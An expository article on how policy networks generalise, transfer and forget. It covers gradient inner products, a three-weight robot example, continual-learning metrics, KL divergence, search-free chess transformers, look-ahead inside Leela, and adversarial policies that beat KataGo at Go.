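# How policy networks generalise, adapt and forget

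## What a policy network is and why one update changes many actions

A policy network is a neural network that chooses actions. Its input describes the current situation (a chessboard, a camera image, the text of a conversation so far), and its output is a probability for each action the system could take next. Such networks play board games and video games, steer robots, and write text, where each action is the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that turn inputs into outputs. The network uses the same weights in almost every situation, so an adjustment for one situation alters behaviour in others, including ones that never came up in training. This is why a policy network can act sensibly in a new situation, and why training it on a new task can ruin an old skill.

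### States, actions, rewards and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts) improves by trial and error. At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward r, a number that scores what just happened. Often the agent observes only part of the state. Kevin Murphy's survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is straight ahead. The same view of a door may then occur in many places, and each place may require a different action. By convention, s also stands for the information the agent has, even when it is incomplete.

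A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, a probability for each possible action, written π(a|s). What the policy should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from some moment onward, usually with a discount on later ones. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps counts for 0.86. Write V(s) for the average return when the agent follows its policy from s, and Q(s,a) for the average return when it takes action a in s and follows the policy after that. The advantage, as *Stochastic Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2017) defines it, is the difference:

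A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action turns out better than the policy's own average in that situation.

A policy network computes π(a|s) in one forward pass, a fixed series of multiplications and additions from input to output, without searching through possible futures. It therefore takes the same time on an easy position as on a hard one. If there are few enough states and actions, a policy can instead be stored in a lookup table with one row per state. Each row is independent of the rest, so the table gives no answer, or at best a default, for a state that is missing from it. A planner uses a model of how the world responds to actions. For each decision, it tries out sequences of actions in the model and compares where they lead.

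A policy network resembles a reflex in that it chooses an action in a single pass, without a search procedure around it. The comparison is limited, because the absence of an outside search doesn't tell us what a deep network's many layers may have learned to compute within that pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering also makes many passes, each producing a piece of a word that influences the next. The comparison does hold when the goal changes. A planner can work out a new plan from the same model of the world, but a policy network's weights hold only the finished answer, so either the new goal must appear in the input or someone must change the weights.

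### The policy-gradient update

Training by policy gradient changes the weights, collectively θ, after each action (in practice after a batch of them):

θ ← θ + η · A(s,a) · ∇log π(a|s)

Here η is the step size, and ∇log π(a|s) is the gradient, which lists how fast the log-probability of the action changes as each weight increases. The update moves the weights to make the action more likely if it did better than average, and less likely if it did worse.

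The logarithm comes from rewriting the gradient as an average that an agent can estimate by acting. For a single decision with reward r(a), the expected reward is the sum over actions of π(a|s)·r(a), and its gradient is the sum of r(a)·∇π(a|s). Since ∇π = π·∇log π, this gradient equals the average of r(a)·∇log π(a|s) over actions drawn from the policy. REINFORCE, the oldest method of the family, uses this estimate with the whole return in place of r(a). Subtracting V(s) from the return replaces it with the advantage. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the probabilities always sum to one and the average of ∇log π(a|s) is therefore zero, and it makes the estimate much less noisy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that although the policy gradient formula is easy to write, its value is hard to estimate, and presents noise as the central difficulty.

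### The effect on another situation

Suppose the agent has just made one update for action a in situation s. The weights have moved by δ = η·A(s,a)·∇log π(a|s). For a small enough move, any smooth function of the weights changes by about the inner product of its own gradient with δ. (To take an inner product, multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results.) Apply this to the log-probability of some action a′ in a different situation s′:

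Δlog π(a′|s′) ≈ η · A(s,a) · ⟨∇log π(a|s), ∇log π(a′|s′)⟩

The equation applies even if the agent has never been in s′. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, reinforcing a in s also makes a′ more likely in s′. If they point in broadly opposite directions, a′ becomes less likely. If the two log-probabilities share no weights, the inner product is zero and the probability of a′ in s′ does not change.

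Whether the change does any good is a separate matter, since the formula has no term for what s′ calls for. One can put such a term in. Let J(s′) be the expected return from choosing an action in s′ by the current policy, with the values Q(s′,a′) held fixed. The same reasoning gives

ΔJ(s′) ≈ η · A(s,a) · ⟨∇log π(a|s), ∇J(s′)⟩

and now the sign has a meaning. When the update for s lies in a direction that also improves J(s′), the result is transfer. When it lies in a direction that worsens J(s′), the result is interference, harm to behaviour in one situation from an update for another. One mechanism produces both, and the two situations' demands on the weights settle which of them occurs.

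Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, state this identity in terms of losses (measures of error that training reduces). If the loss gradients of two examples have a positive inner product, learning either example improves performance on the other, and if the inner product is negative, learning either undoes some of the learning on the other. They wrote this for supervised learning, where the correct answers are known, and regard the extension to reinforcement learning as straightforward. They also point out that examples using separate weights cannot interfere with each other but cannot transfer either, so preventing forgetting by keeping weights separate reduces the network's ability to generalise. Their method instead encourages gradients to align. On a series of rotated-digit tasks with 500 stored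 examples, it retained 82.1 per cent accuracy, against 77.8 per cent for rehearsing stored examples without encouraging alignment.

### A policy with three weights

A robot moves along corridors and comes to two junctions, A and B. At each it can go left or right. Its input has three entries: the first is 1 at any junction, the second is 1 only at A, the third is 1 only at B. So x_A = (1,1,0) and x_B = (1,0,1). The policy has one weight per entry and goes right with probability

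π(right|x) = σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The number w·x is called the logit. A logit of 0 means left and right are equally likely, and a large positive logit means the policy will almost certainly choose right. The gradients are ∇log π(right|x) = (1 − π(right|x))·x and ∇log π(left|x) = −π(right|x)·x.

The robot starts with w = (0,0,0), so it picks at random everywhere. A correct turn earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so the average reward is 0 and the advantage of a correct turn is 1. If right is the correct turn at A and the robot takes it, one update with step size 2 changes the weights by 2 · 1 · 0.5 · (1,1,0), which gives w = (1,1,0). The logit at A is now 2, and the probability of going right there is 0.88. At B, where the robot has never been, the logit is now 1 and the probability of going right has risen from 0.50 to 0.73, because the first weight, the one for "some junction or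 other", applies at both junctions.

If "right" is also correct at B, the same step improves the robot's performance there without any training at B, but if "left" is correct, it makes performance there worse. The inner product between "right at A" and "right at B" is 0.25, and between "right at A" and "left at B" it is −0.25.

If left is correct at B and the robot now trains only there, every update is a negative multiple of x_B, whichever way the robot turns. Going left has a positive advantage and a gradient along −x_B, while going right has a negative advantage and a gradient along +x_B. After a total movement t in the −x_B direction, the weights are (1 − t, 1, −t), and the logit is 2 − t at A and 1 − 2t at B. At t = 2 the robot goes left at B 95 per cent of the time, but its logit at A is 0, so it chooses at random there. Before this training at B, it chose correctly at A 88 per cent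 of the time, and it has had no further training at A since.

A lookup table, with one adjustable logit for each junction, behaves quite differently under the same steps.

| Probability of the correct turn | At the start | After one step at A | After training at B (t = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, junction A | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Shared weights, junction B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Table, junction A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
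| Table, junction B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

With the table, there is no transfer or forgetting between A and B. Their gradients have no nonzero entries in common, so every inner product between them is zero.

The network fails to keep both skills because of the order of the training data, since three weights are enough for both. Any weights of the form (0, c, −c) with c positive solve both junctions, and c = 3 gives 95 per cent correct at each. Training on A and B in equal parts from the start leads straight to such weights, because the two updates cancel in the first weight and what remains points along (0, 1, −1).

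The same holds at a more realistic size. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained a network with two hidden layers on twenty tasks, each using handwritten digits at a different rotation. With the data from all tasks shuffled together, the network reached an average accuracy of 0.89 after five passes. With the tasks in sequence, it ended at 0.53 after one pass over each task and 0.43 after five, so more practice on each task made the result worse. They also tried a separate small network for each task, which is roughly the table's solution. This prevented forgetting, but average accuracy after five passes was 0.67, well below the shuffled result. Each separate network had a twentieth of the hidden units, so the lack of sharing doesn't fully explain the gap. McCloskey and Cohen had already described this kind of forgetting in 1989, in networks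 learning sums.

### The inner product in large networks

A network with more than two actions has one logit per action, and the formula then splits into three factors. The first depends on the situation under observation. It converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, and it shrinks as an action nears certainty. The second is the neural tangent kernel, a table of inner products between the logits' gradients in the two situations, which measures how strongly the situations are coupled. The third depends on the situation of the update and gives the direction in which training pushes the logits there. In the robot's case, the kernel is x_A·x_B = 1 and the other two factors both start at 0.5, which gives the earlier figure of 0.25. Ren and Sutherland worked out this form for language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study why models refuse harmless requests,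 and *Janus-MOPD* (2026) applies it to a model that learns from several teacher models at once.

The coupling is strong in real language models. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) compared the internal features that two models of about three billion weights compute for different texts, just before the last layer turns them into word probabilities. The cosine between two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in the other. One part of the kernel is the inner product of these features. Tomihari proves that as long as these products aren't negative, this part of an update on a rewarded answer pushes up the word the model produced more than any other word, in every context. Since the model mostly produces words to which it already gives high probability, its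 predictions become more confident overall. Tomihari offers this as an explanation of why language models tend to give less varied answers after reinforcement learning.

Interference can occur even within a single problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, had small language models write eight answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they made one policy-gradient update, measured how the likelihood of the right answers had changed, and restored the original weights. For one of the models, the update made right answers less likely on a sizeable share of problems. The cause was the penalty on wrong answers, many of which were nearly right and so shared most of their reasoning with the right ones. Without the penalties,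 the increase in the likelihood of right answers was several times larger on many problems.

Penalties also have benefits that a one-step measurement on right answers misses, since a full training run without them ended 1.3 per cent lower on average. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call tools. According to its theorem, the harm is greater when right and wrong actions have very similar features, and also when the model had given the wrong actions a low probability.

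### Where the first-order account fails

The formula is an approximation, and in the robot example it is less accurate for larger steps. For the step of size 2, it predicts that the log-probability of "right" at B rises by 0.5, but the true rise is 0.38. For a step a tenth as large, it predicts 0.05 and the true rise is 0.049. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method blocks any update that has a negative inner product with the gradients of earlier tasks. They say this test assumes that steps are small enough for the network to behave almost linearly and that the stored examples represent the earlier tasks well.

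Training runs consist of thousands of steps, and over that distance curvature matters. Suppose training on an old task has converged. Its loss then sits near the bottom of a valley, where the slope is close to zero in every direction, and the inner product of a near-zero gradient with anything is near zero. A new task can still carry the weights up the valley's side. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, write the change in the old loss exactly as

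ΔL = g·δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

where g is the old task's gradient, δ the total movement of the weights during later training, and H the curvature, averaged in a certain way along the path. The inner-product account keeps only g·δ.

A four-billion-weight language model learned programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in that order, by reinforcement learning. Its mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 at the end. Yet the cosine between the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero, so explaining the drop seems to require the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. This comparison is indirect, because the cosine was measured in a run that mixed all four subjects, while the drop occurred in the sequential run. The neurons that changed most under training on one subject overlapped little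 with those that changed most under another. But the neurons most active in mathematics overlapped a great deal with those most active in question answering, so an update for one subject could affect the other through shared neurons. Along the directions identified as harmful, the mathematics loss curved four to seven times as sharply as along comparable random directions.

Counting how often gradients conflict, meaning that the cosine between them is negative, is a poor substitute for measuring harm. In very large networks two gradients are usually almost at right angles, so their cosine is near zero and its sign means little. *MorphAct* (2026), which studies a robot policy, reports a mean cosine between the gradients of different tasks of 0.001 in one part of the network and 0.003 in another, with 48 per cent of measurements negative, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Even between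 two batches from the same task, 39 per cent were negative in the part that handles vision and language. The study also took actual update steps and measured how the losses changed, which seems sounder. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the frequency of conflicting gradients during training did not correlate well with the quality of the resulting multi-task model. Yu and colleagues, in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), had argued more narrowly that conflict does damage when it coincides with high curvature and one task's gradient is much larger than another's. In that case the linear estimate understates the harm to the task with the smaller gradient. The 2023 result is evidence against using conflict alone as a predictor, but weaker evidence against using the three conditions together.

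A large inner product also does not always indicate good generalisation. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) compared the coupling between examples with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training cases and on new ones. In image classification, networks with weak coupling generalised better. In temporal-difference learning, where a network learns to predict returns partly from its own later predictions, weak coupling tended to go with memorising the training cases. For policy-gradient agents, they mostly found no strong relation at any given amount of training data. The inner product explains the effect of a small step, but it is not enough on its own to predict the outcome of a long training run.

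### What can change: observations, dynamics, rewards

Distribution shift is a change from training in the situations, dynamics or rewards that a policy encounters. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) treats new rewards, new dynamics and incomplete observation as separate problems, which they are for a policy network.

The robot with weights (0, 3, −3) chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time at both junctions. If its weights are frozen and its sensors then blur, so that junction A reads (1, 0.8, 0.2), the observations have shifted. The logit drops from 3 to 1.8, but the robot still goes right 86 per cent of the time because the new input resembles the old one, and right is still the correct action. If the sensors work normally but the wires to the wheels are crossed, so that the command "right" turns the robot left, the dynamics have shifted, meaning that the same action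 in the same state leads somewhere else. If only the goal moves, to the other corridor, the reward has shifted. In these last two cases, the input at A is the same as in training, so the frozen network still issues "right" 95 per cent of the time.

A policy network can generalise zero-shot, meaning perform in situations not used in training with no further weight updates, only to the extent that the change is visible in its input. Designers can add the necessary information. A network whose input includes a description of the goal can respond to a new reward, and one whose input includes recent history can detect that its commands are having unusual effects. Jeen tested the use of recent history on simulated walking bodies. The agents trained with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then faced 1.0 times, which is between the training values, and 2.0 times, which is beyond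 them. When the input contains no sign of the change, only new training will help, and that brings back interference.

The agent can also cause a shift itself. As its policy improves, it visits different states, and states it used to visit often may drop out of its training data.

### Forgetting, plasticity and how to score them

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier skill caused by training on something new. Loss of plasticity is a decline, over long training, in the network's ability to learn from new data. Either can cause a low score on a task, but one can occur without the other. The robot that was reduced to guessing at A had weights (−1, 1, −2). One more step of size 2 on "right" at A changes them to (0, 2, −2), and the robot then chooses correctly 88 per cent of the time at each junction. It had forgotten A but could still learn as quickly as before. Ding and colleagues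 saw much the same in their language model, where a short return to training on mathematics brought the score from 57.7 back to 66.0.

If training at B continues to t = 6, the opposite problem appears in a crude form. The logit at A is then −4, so the robot turns right at A less than 2 per cent of the time, and the average update there is about fourteen times smaller than it was at even odds. The robot could still learn the correct turn, but slowly. Large networks lose plasticity in less obvious ways over long training.

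To put numbers on all this, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the network on every task after each stage of training. Let R(i,j) be the accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to i in order, T the number of tasks, and b(i) the accuracy on task i at random initialisation. Then

Backward transfer = 1/(T−1) · Σ [R(T,i) − R(i,i)], summed over i = 1 to T−1

Forward transfer = 1/(T−1) · Σ [R(i−1,i) − b(i)], summed over i = 2 to T

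Backward transfer is each task's final accuracy minus its accuracy just after its own training, and strongly negative values mean forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier tasks help or hurt accuracy on a task before any training on it. Using the probability of the correct turn as accuracy, the robot's backward transfer is 0.50 − 0.88 = −0.38 and its forward transfer is 0.27 − 0.50 = −0.23. Neither figure measures loss of plasticity, which would lower R(i,i), the accuracy on each task just after training on it, for later tasks relative to what a fresh network achieves.

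Readers who compare papers need to check the definitions, because papers use the same names for different formulas. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) keeps the formula for backward transfer but defines forward transfer as R(i,i) minus the accuracy of a separate model trained on task i alone. The robot then scores about −0.03, because it reaches 95 per cent at B and a fresh robot with the same amount of training there would reach 98 per cent. *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2019) averages over all pairs of an earlier and a later task, and its forward transfer subtracts no baseline, so random guessing among ten classes scores 0.1 and looks like slight positive transfer.

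Papers also report backward transfer on different scales. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use fractions, such as −0.40 for the digit network after five passes per task. *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) uses percentage points, such as −96.39 for plain sequential training on a set of small photographs. Papers that report "forgetting" instead usually flip the sign, so a large positive number is bad.

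### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Accuracy says whether a policy still works. A different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, says how far its probabilities have moved, whether or not the movement did harm. For two distributions p and q over the same actions,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log [p(a)/q(a)]

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. At junction A, the robot's old policy went right with probability 0.88, and the policy after training at B goes right with probability 0.50. KL(old‖new) is therefore 0.33, and KL(new‖old) is 0.43.

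The gap can be much wider than that. KL(old‖new) weights each action by how often the old policy took it, so it grows without limit as the new policy stops taking an action the old one took regularly. KL(new‖old) weights each action by how often the new policy takes it, so it is large when the new policy often takes an action the old one almost never took. If the old policy chose evenly between two actions and the new one always chooses the first, KL(new‖old) is log 2, about 0.69, while KL(old‖new) is infinite.

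Both orders are in use. According to Murphy's survey, the algorithms TRPO and VMPO both keep each update small, TRPO by limiting KL(old‖new) and VMPO by limiting KL(new‖old). Murphy also writes that VMPO's order encourages the new policy to cover all of the old one's modes, meaning its separate clusters of likely actions. The usual account is the reverse, because dropping one of two modes adds very little to KL(new‖old), as the even split above shows. In the language-model training that Tomihari analyses, the objective subtracts a multiple of KL(new‖reference) from the reward, where the reference is the model before reinforcement learning.

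All these methods average the divergence over a set of situations, usually the ones that come up in current training. While the robot trains at B, the average does not include A. The policy at A can therefore fall from 88 to 50 per cent without counting towards a limit on the divergence.

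## Chess without search: choosing moves in positions never seen

Soon after the opening, a chess game usually reaches a position that didn't occur in earlier games, and a table of stored moves no longer helps. A policy network can still propose a move. Chess is convenient for testing whether such moves are good, because a strong engine can grade any move in any position.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, contained a policy network that first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by policy gradient in games against itself. The network only suggested moves, while a tree search explored many continuations and chose the move to play. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned from self-play alone and also mastered chess, again with search.

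### Fifteen billion engine scores

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play with no search at all. They took ten million games from the website Lichess, most of them between people of very mixed ability. The engine Stockfish 16, which does search, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion scores from about 530 million positions. They used the scores to train transformers, the type of network behind language models, with 9, 136 and 270 million weights. All training was supervised, with no trial and error.

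Their main models are not quite policy networks. The network receives a position together with one legal move and predicts how good the move is. To choose, the program runs the network once for every legal move, about thirty times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest score. It never examines the opponent's replies. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a true policy network, by behavioural cloning, which means training a network to reproduce an expert's chosen action. This was clearly weaker. At nine million weights and with a million games, it solved 65.7 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, against 83.3 per cent for the version that scores moves one by one. One reason is that a position supplies a single best move but some thirty scores. With equal numbers of training examples, though, the scoring version was still 252 Elo points ahead. (Elo ratings measure playing strength.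 A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91 per cent, and a lead of 252 means about 81.)

In a tournament among programs, the results were as follows.

| Player | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | none | 2,007 | 85.5 |
| Transformer, 136 million | none | 2,224 | 92.1 |
| Transformer, 270 million | none | 2,299 | 93.5 |
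| AlphaZero, policy network only | none | 1,620 | 61.0 |
| AlphaZero, value network only | one move ahead | 1,853 | 82.1 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2,502 | 95.8 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2,706 | 99.1 |

The word "grandmaster" in the title rests on the largest model's rating of 2,895, earned in 174 blitz games against people on Lichess. Against bots there, its rating was 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues aren't sure why the two differ so much. People and bots seldom play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on the same scale, and people tend to resign lost positions that a bot would play on. Chess masters who reviewed the games also found that in most of its losses to bots, the model made a single tactical blunder that the bot exploited. The 2,895 rating therefore describes fast online games against people, and nobody calibrated it under tournament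 conditions.

The program also had a little help from Stockfish. The network receives the current board without the history of the game, so it cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which is a draw. It also gives all overwhelmingly winning moves much the same score, so it could keep switching between winning plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice. This affects how reliably the program finishes won games, but has little effect on how it reaches winning positions.

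The largest training set contains 14.7 per cent of the boards in the test games, mostly from the first few moves, and 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting boards. Ruoss and colleagues kept these duplicates, arguing that removing them would distort the mix of positions, and they give no scores for the new boards alone. The largest model picked Stockfish's best move on 69.4 per cent of test boards. Even if it was right on every duplicate, it must have been right on 64.1 per cent of the others. The same calculation lowers its puzzle score only from 93.5 to 93.4 per cent, so recall of exact positions explains little of the result. Many of the "new" boards may still differ from a training board by only one irrelevant pawn.

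Repetition within the training data did more damage. The main models trained on each distinct position equally often. When Ruoss and colleagues instead drew positions as often as they occur in real games, so that popular openings were repeated, a small model's puzzle score fell from 83.3 to 49.9 per cent. With only ten thousand games, networks of seven million weights or more began to overfit, fitting the training positions better and better while doing worse on others. With a hundred thousand games this did not happen, and larger networks did better.

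Search still makes the same network much stronger. AlphaZero gained 882 rating points from 400 simulations per move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 1,658 for its network's bare policy and 3,251 for the same network with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. Different papers rate their networks against different opponents, so 1,658 here and 1,620 for AlphaZero's policy needn't mean similar strength. Some bare policies are stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a policy network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero, that won all five of its games against a human rated above 2,100. *Chessformer* (2026) trains a network of 191 million weights to choose moves directly by imitating Leela. Chessformer networks have finished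 ahead of Stockfish and other engines in several elite tournaments when used inside the full Leela engine, with search.

### Unfamiliar boards and altered rules

A fairer test of generalisation uses boards that could not have come up in training. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million weights by behavioural cloning, so this one does choose its move in a single pass. They used the data of Ruoss and colleagues, but first removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions. In the removed positions, a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. In ordinary chess, both arise only when a pawn reaches the far end and becomes another piece. The network can choose illegal moves, so whether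 its moves are legal is a separate test.

| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) | Among Stockfish's top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Ordinary game positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Puzzles of the excluded kinds | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
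| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

The rules of chess carry over best to unfamiliar positions. Even on artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, nine in ten of the network's moves were legal. In the puzzles of the excluded kinds, it made four illegal moves, all with a pinned piece, one that shields its own king from attack. It handled the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece correctly. A knight moves the same way on every board, so updates from very different positions should push the shared weights in compatible directions. The inner-product account predicts transfer in that case. During training, the network first learned to move only its own side's pieces, then to find legal moves on ordinary boards and, soon afterwards, on unusual ones.

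The network solved short tactical puzzles nearly as well when the positions were unusual. Each puzzle has one good move and a short solution, and the network found the whole solution in 54.7 per cent of the unusual puzzles, against 58.8 per cent of the ordinary ones. In game positions with extra pieces, it agreed with Stockfish little more than half as often as usual. Part of that drop may come from the stage of the game, since the extra pieces come from pawn promotions, which happen late, while the ordinary test set covers all stages.

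The high top-ten figure for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game, is less impressive than it seems. A starting position has at most twenty legal moves, and neither Stockfish nor the network ever chose any of the eight that advance a pawn one square. A random pick from the remaining twelve would fall in the top ten 83 per cent of the time.

Whole games show the loss more clearly. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened levels of Stockfish. It finished between levels 2 and 3 in ordinary chess but between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960, even though Stockfish had played the first ten moves of each Chess960 game for both sides. Yet on Lichess, against people and bots, its ratings for the two games were almost the same, at 1,550 and 1,571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people can't use their memorised openings in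 Chess960 either, while Stockfish searches as usual. If so, the Lichess ratings understate the loss because the opponents got worse too, and games against engines measure it better. Ruoss and colleagues found a similar drop against bots, with their smallest model's rating falling from 2,054 in ordinary chess to 1,539 in Chess960.

In Horde, another variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. About 96 per cent of the network's moves were still legal, but it finished last against five levels of a Stockfish version that knows the variant's rules. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, even though its training never included Black's goal. Taking pieces is usually good in ordinary chess, so the network's habit of capturing happened to serve the new goal. When such a habit works against the goal, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

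### Looking ahead within one pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined whether a Leela policy network considers what will follow a move or only reacts to the current position. The network has fifteen layers and 109 million weights, and it has a Lichess rating of over 2,600 without using any search. At every layer, it keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads pass information between squares. Because each square has its own activations, researchers can investigate which squares hold the information that decides a move.

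The 22,500 puzzles were chosen from a set of 900,000 Lichess puzzles to provide positions where looking ahead would matter. Leela solved each one, but a smaller, weaker version of it did not. Each solution contains at least a first move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up move.

Their main method is activation patching. They first make a small change to the board, such as adding one piece, that greatly alters Leela's preferred move but hardly affects the weaker network. They run Leela on the changed board and store its activations. Then they run it on the original board, replace the activations at one square in one layer with the stored ones, and let the pass finish. If the probability of the right move drops a lot, the choice depended on information held at that square in that layer.

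In the tenth layer, the square where the follow-up move would land was unusually important. Overwriting it lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, which are expected to matter, even the most sensitive square produced an average drop of only 0.55. One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the follow-up's landing square to that of the first move. Jenner and colleagues set this single connection to zero, one number out of about 1.5 million, and the log-odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of puzzles.

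Other heads follow the movement patterns of particular pieces, such as by linking squares a knight's move apart. If the follow-up is a knight move, these heads could show what the knight would attack from its new square. When the experimenters blocked that information in the heads for the relevant piece, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles with solutions longer than three moves. They also trained a probe, a small separate model that reads the activations, to predict the follow-up move. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. The interventions show that Leela uses this information, which the probe alone could not establish.

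These results come from a selected 2.5 per cent of the puzzles. The selection favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, against 47 per cent before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each position. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search, and they don't claim to know the algorithm. Leela also learned from the results of an earlier network's tree search, so its training rewarded it for anticipating what a search would find.

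Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela can process information about boards up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, but that this look-ahead varies strongly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles where the right move ends up with little probability, and concludes that learned priors can override the look-ahead. A network may therefore compute a good continuation but play a different move.

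The comparison with a reflex therefore describes the procedure better than the computation inside the pass. The number of layers still limits that computation. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a small network while keeping its number of weights constant, networks with two layers solved 62.3 per cent of puzzles and those with eight solved 81.3 per cent, but those with sixteen did no better than those with eight.

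### A losing position that ordinary games never reach

Every figure so far is an average over positions that somebody chose or that normal play produced, but an opponent can steer the game into other positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, and with enough search it is far stronger than any human. Its policy network alone plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players. The attacking programs could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo and used a modest search of their own.

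The first attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo's policy network playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Once KataGo had a hand-written rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. So Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the repaired program. It leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Human amateurs beat both attackers easily.

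The table gives the attackers' win rates. The amount of search is the number of positions KataGo examined per move.

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's search | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | passing | none | 99.9 |
| 2022 network with passing rule | ring | none | 100 |
| 2022 network with passing rule | ring | 4,096 | 95.7 |
| 2022 network | ring | 10 million | 72 |
| Retrained, May 2023 | ring, adapted | 4,096 | 47 |
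| Retrained, May 2023 | ring, adapted | 100,000 | 17.5 |
| Retrained, December 2023 | ring, adapted again | 4,096 | 65 |
| Retrained, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |

The ring attack never failed against the bare policy. Search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost 36 of 50 games when searching ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. The search uses the same network to evaluate each position, and those evaluations were badly wrong. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

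Ratings and self-play results couldn't reveal this fault. If such rings arose in one ordinary game in ten thousand and KataGo lost every time, its overall win rate would fall by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, less than any normal test could detect. Self-play also does little to correct the fault, because the training games rarely reach these positions. But an attacker that can steer the game towards a ring wins nearly every time. A Go expert among Wang's colleagues learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90 per cent of games. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

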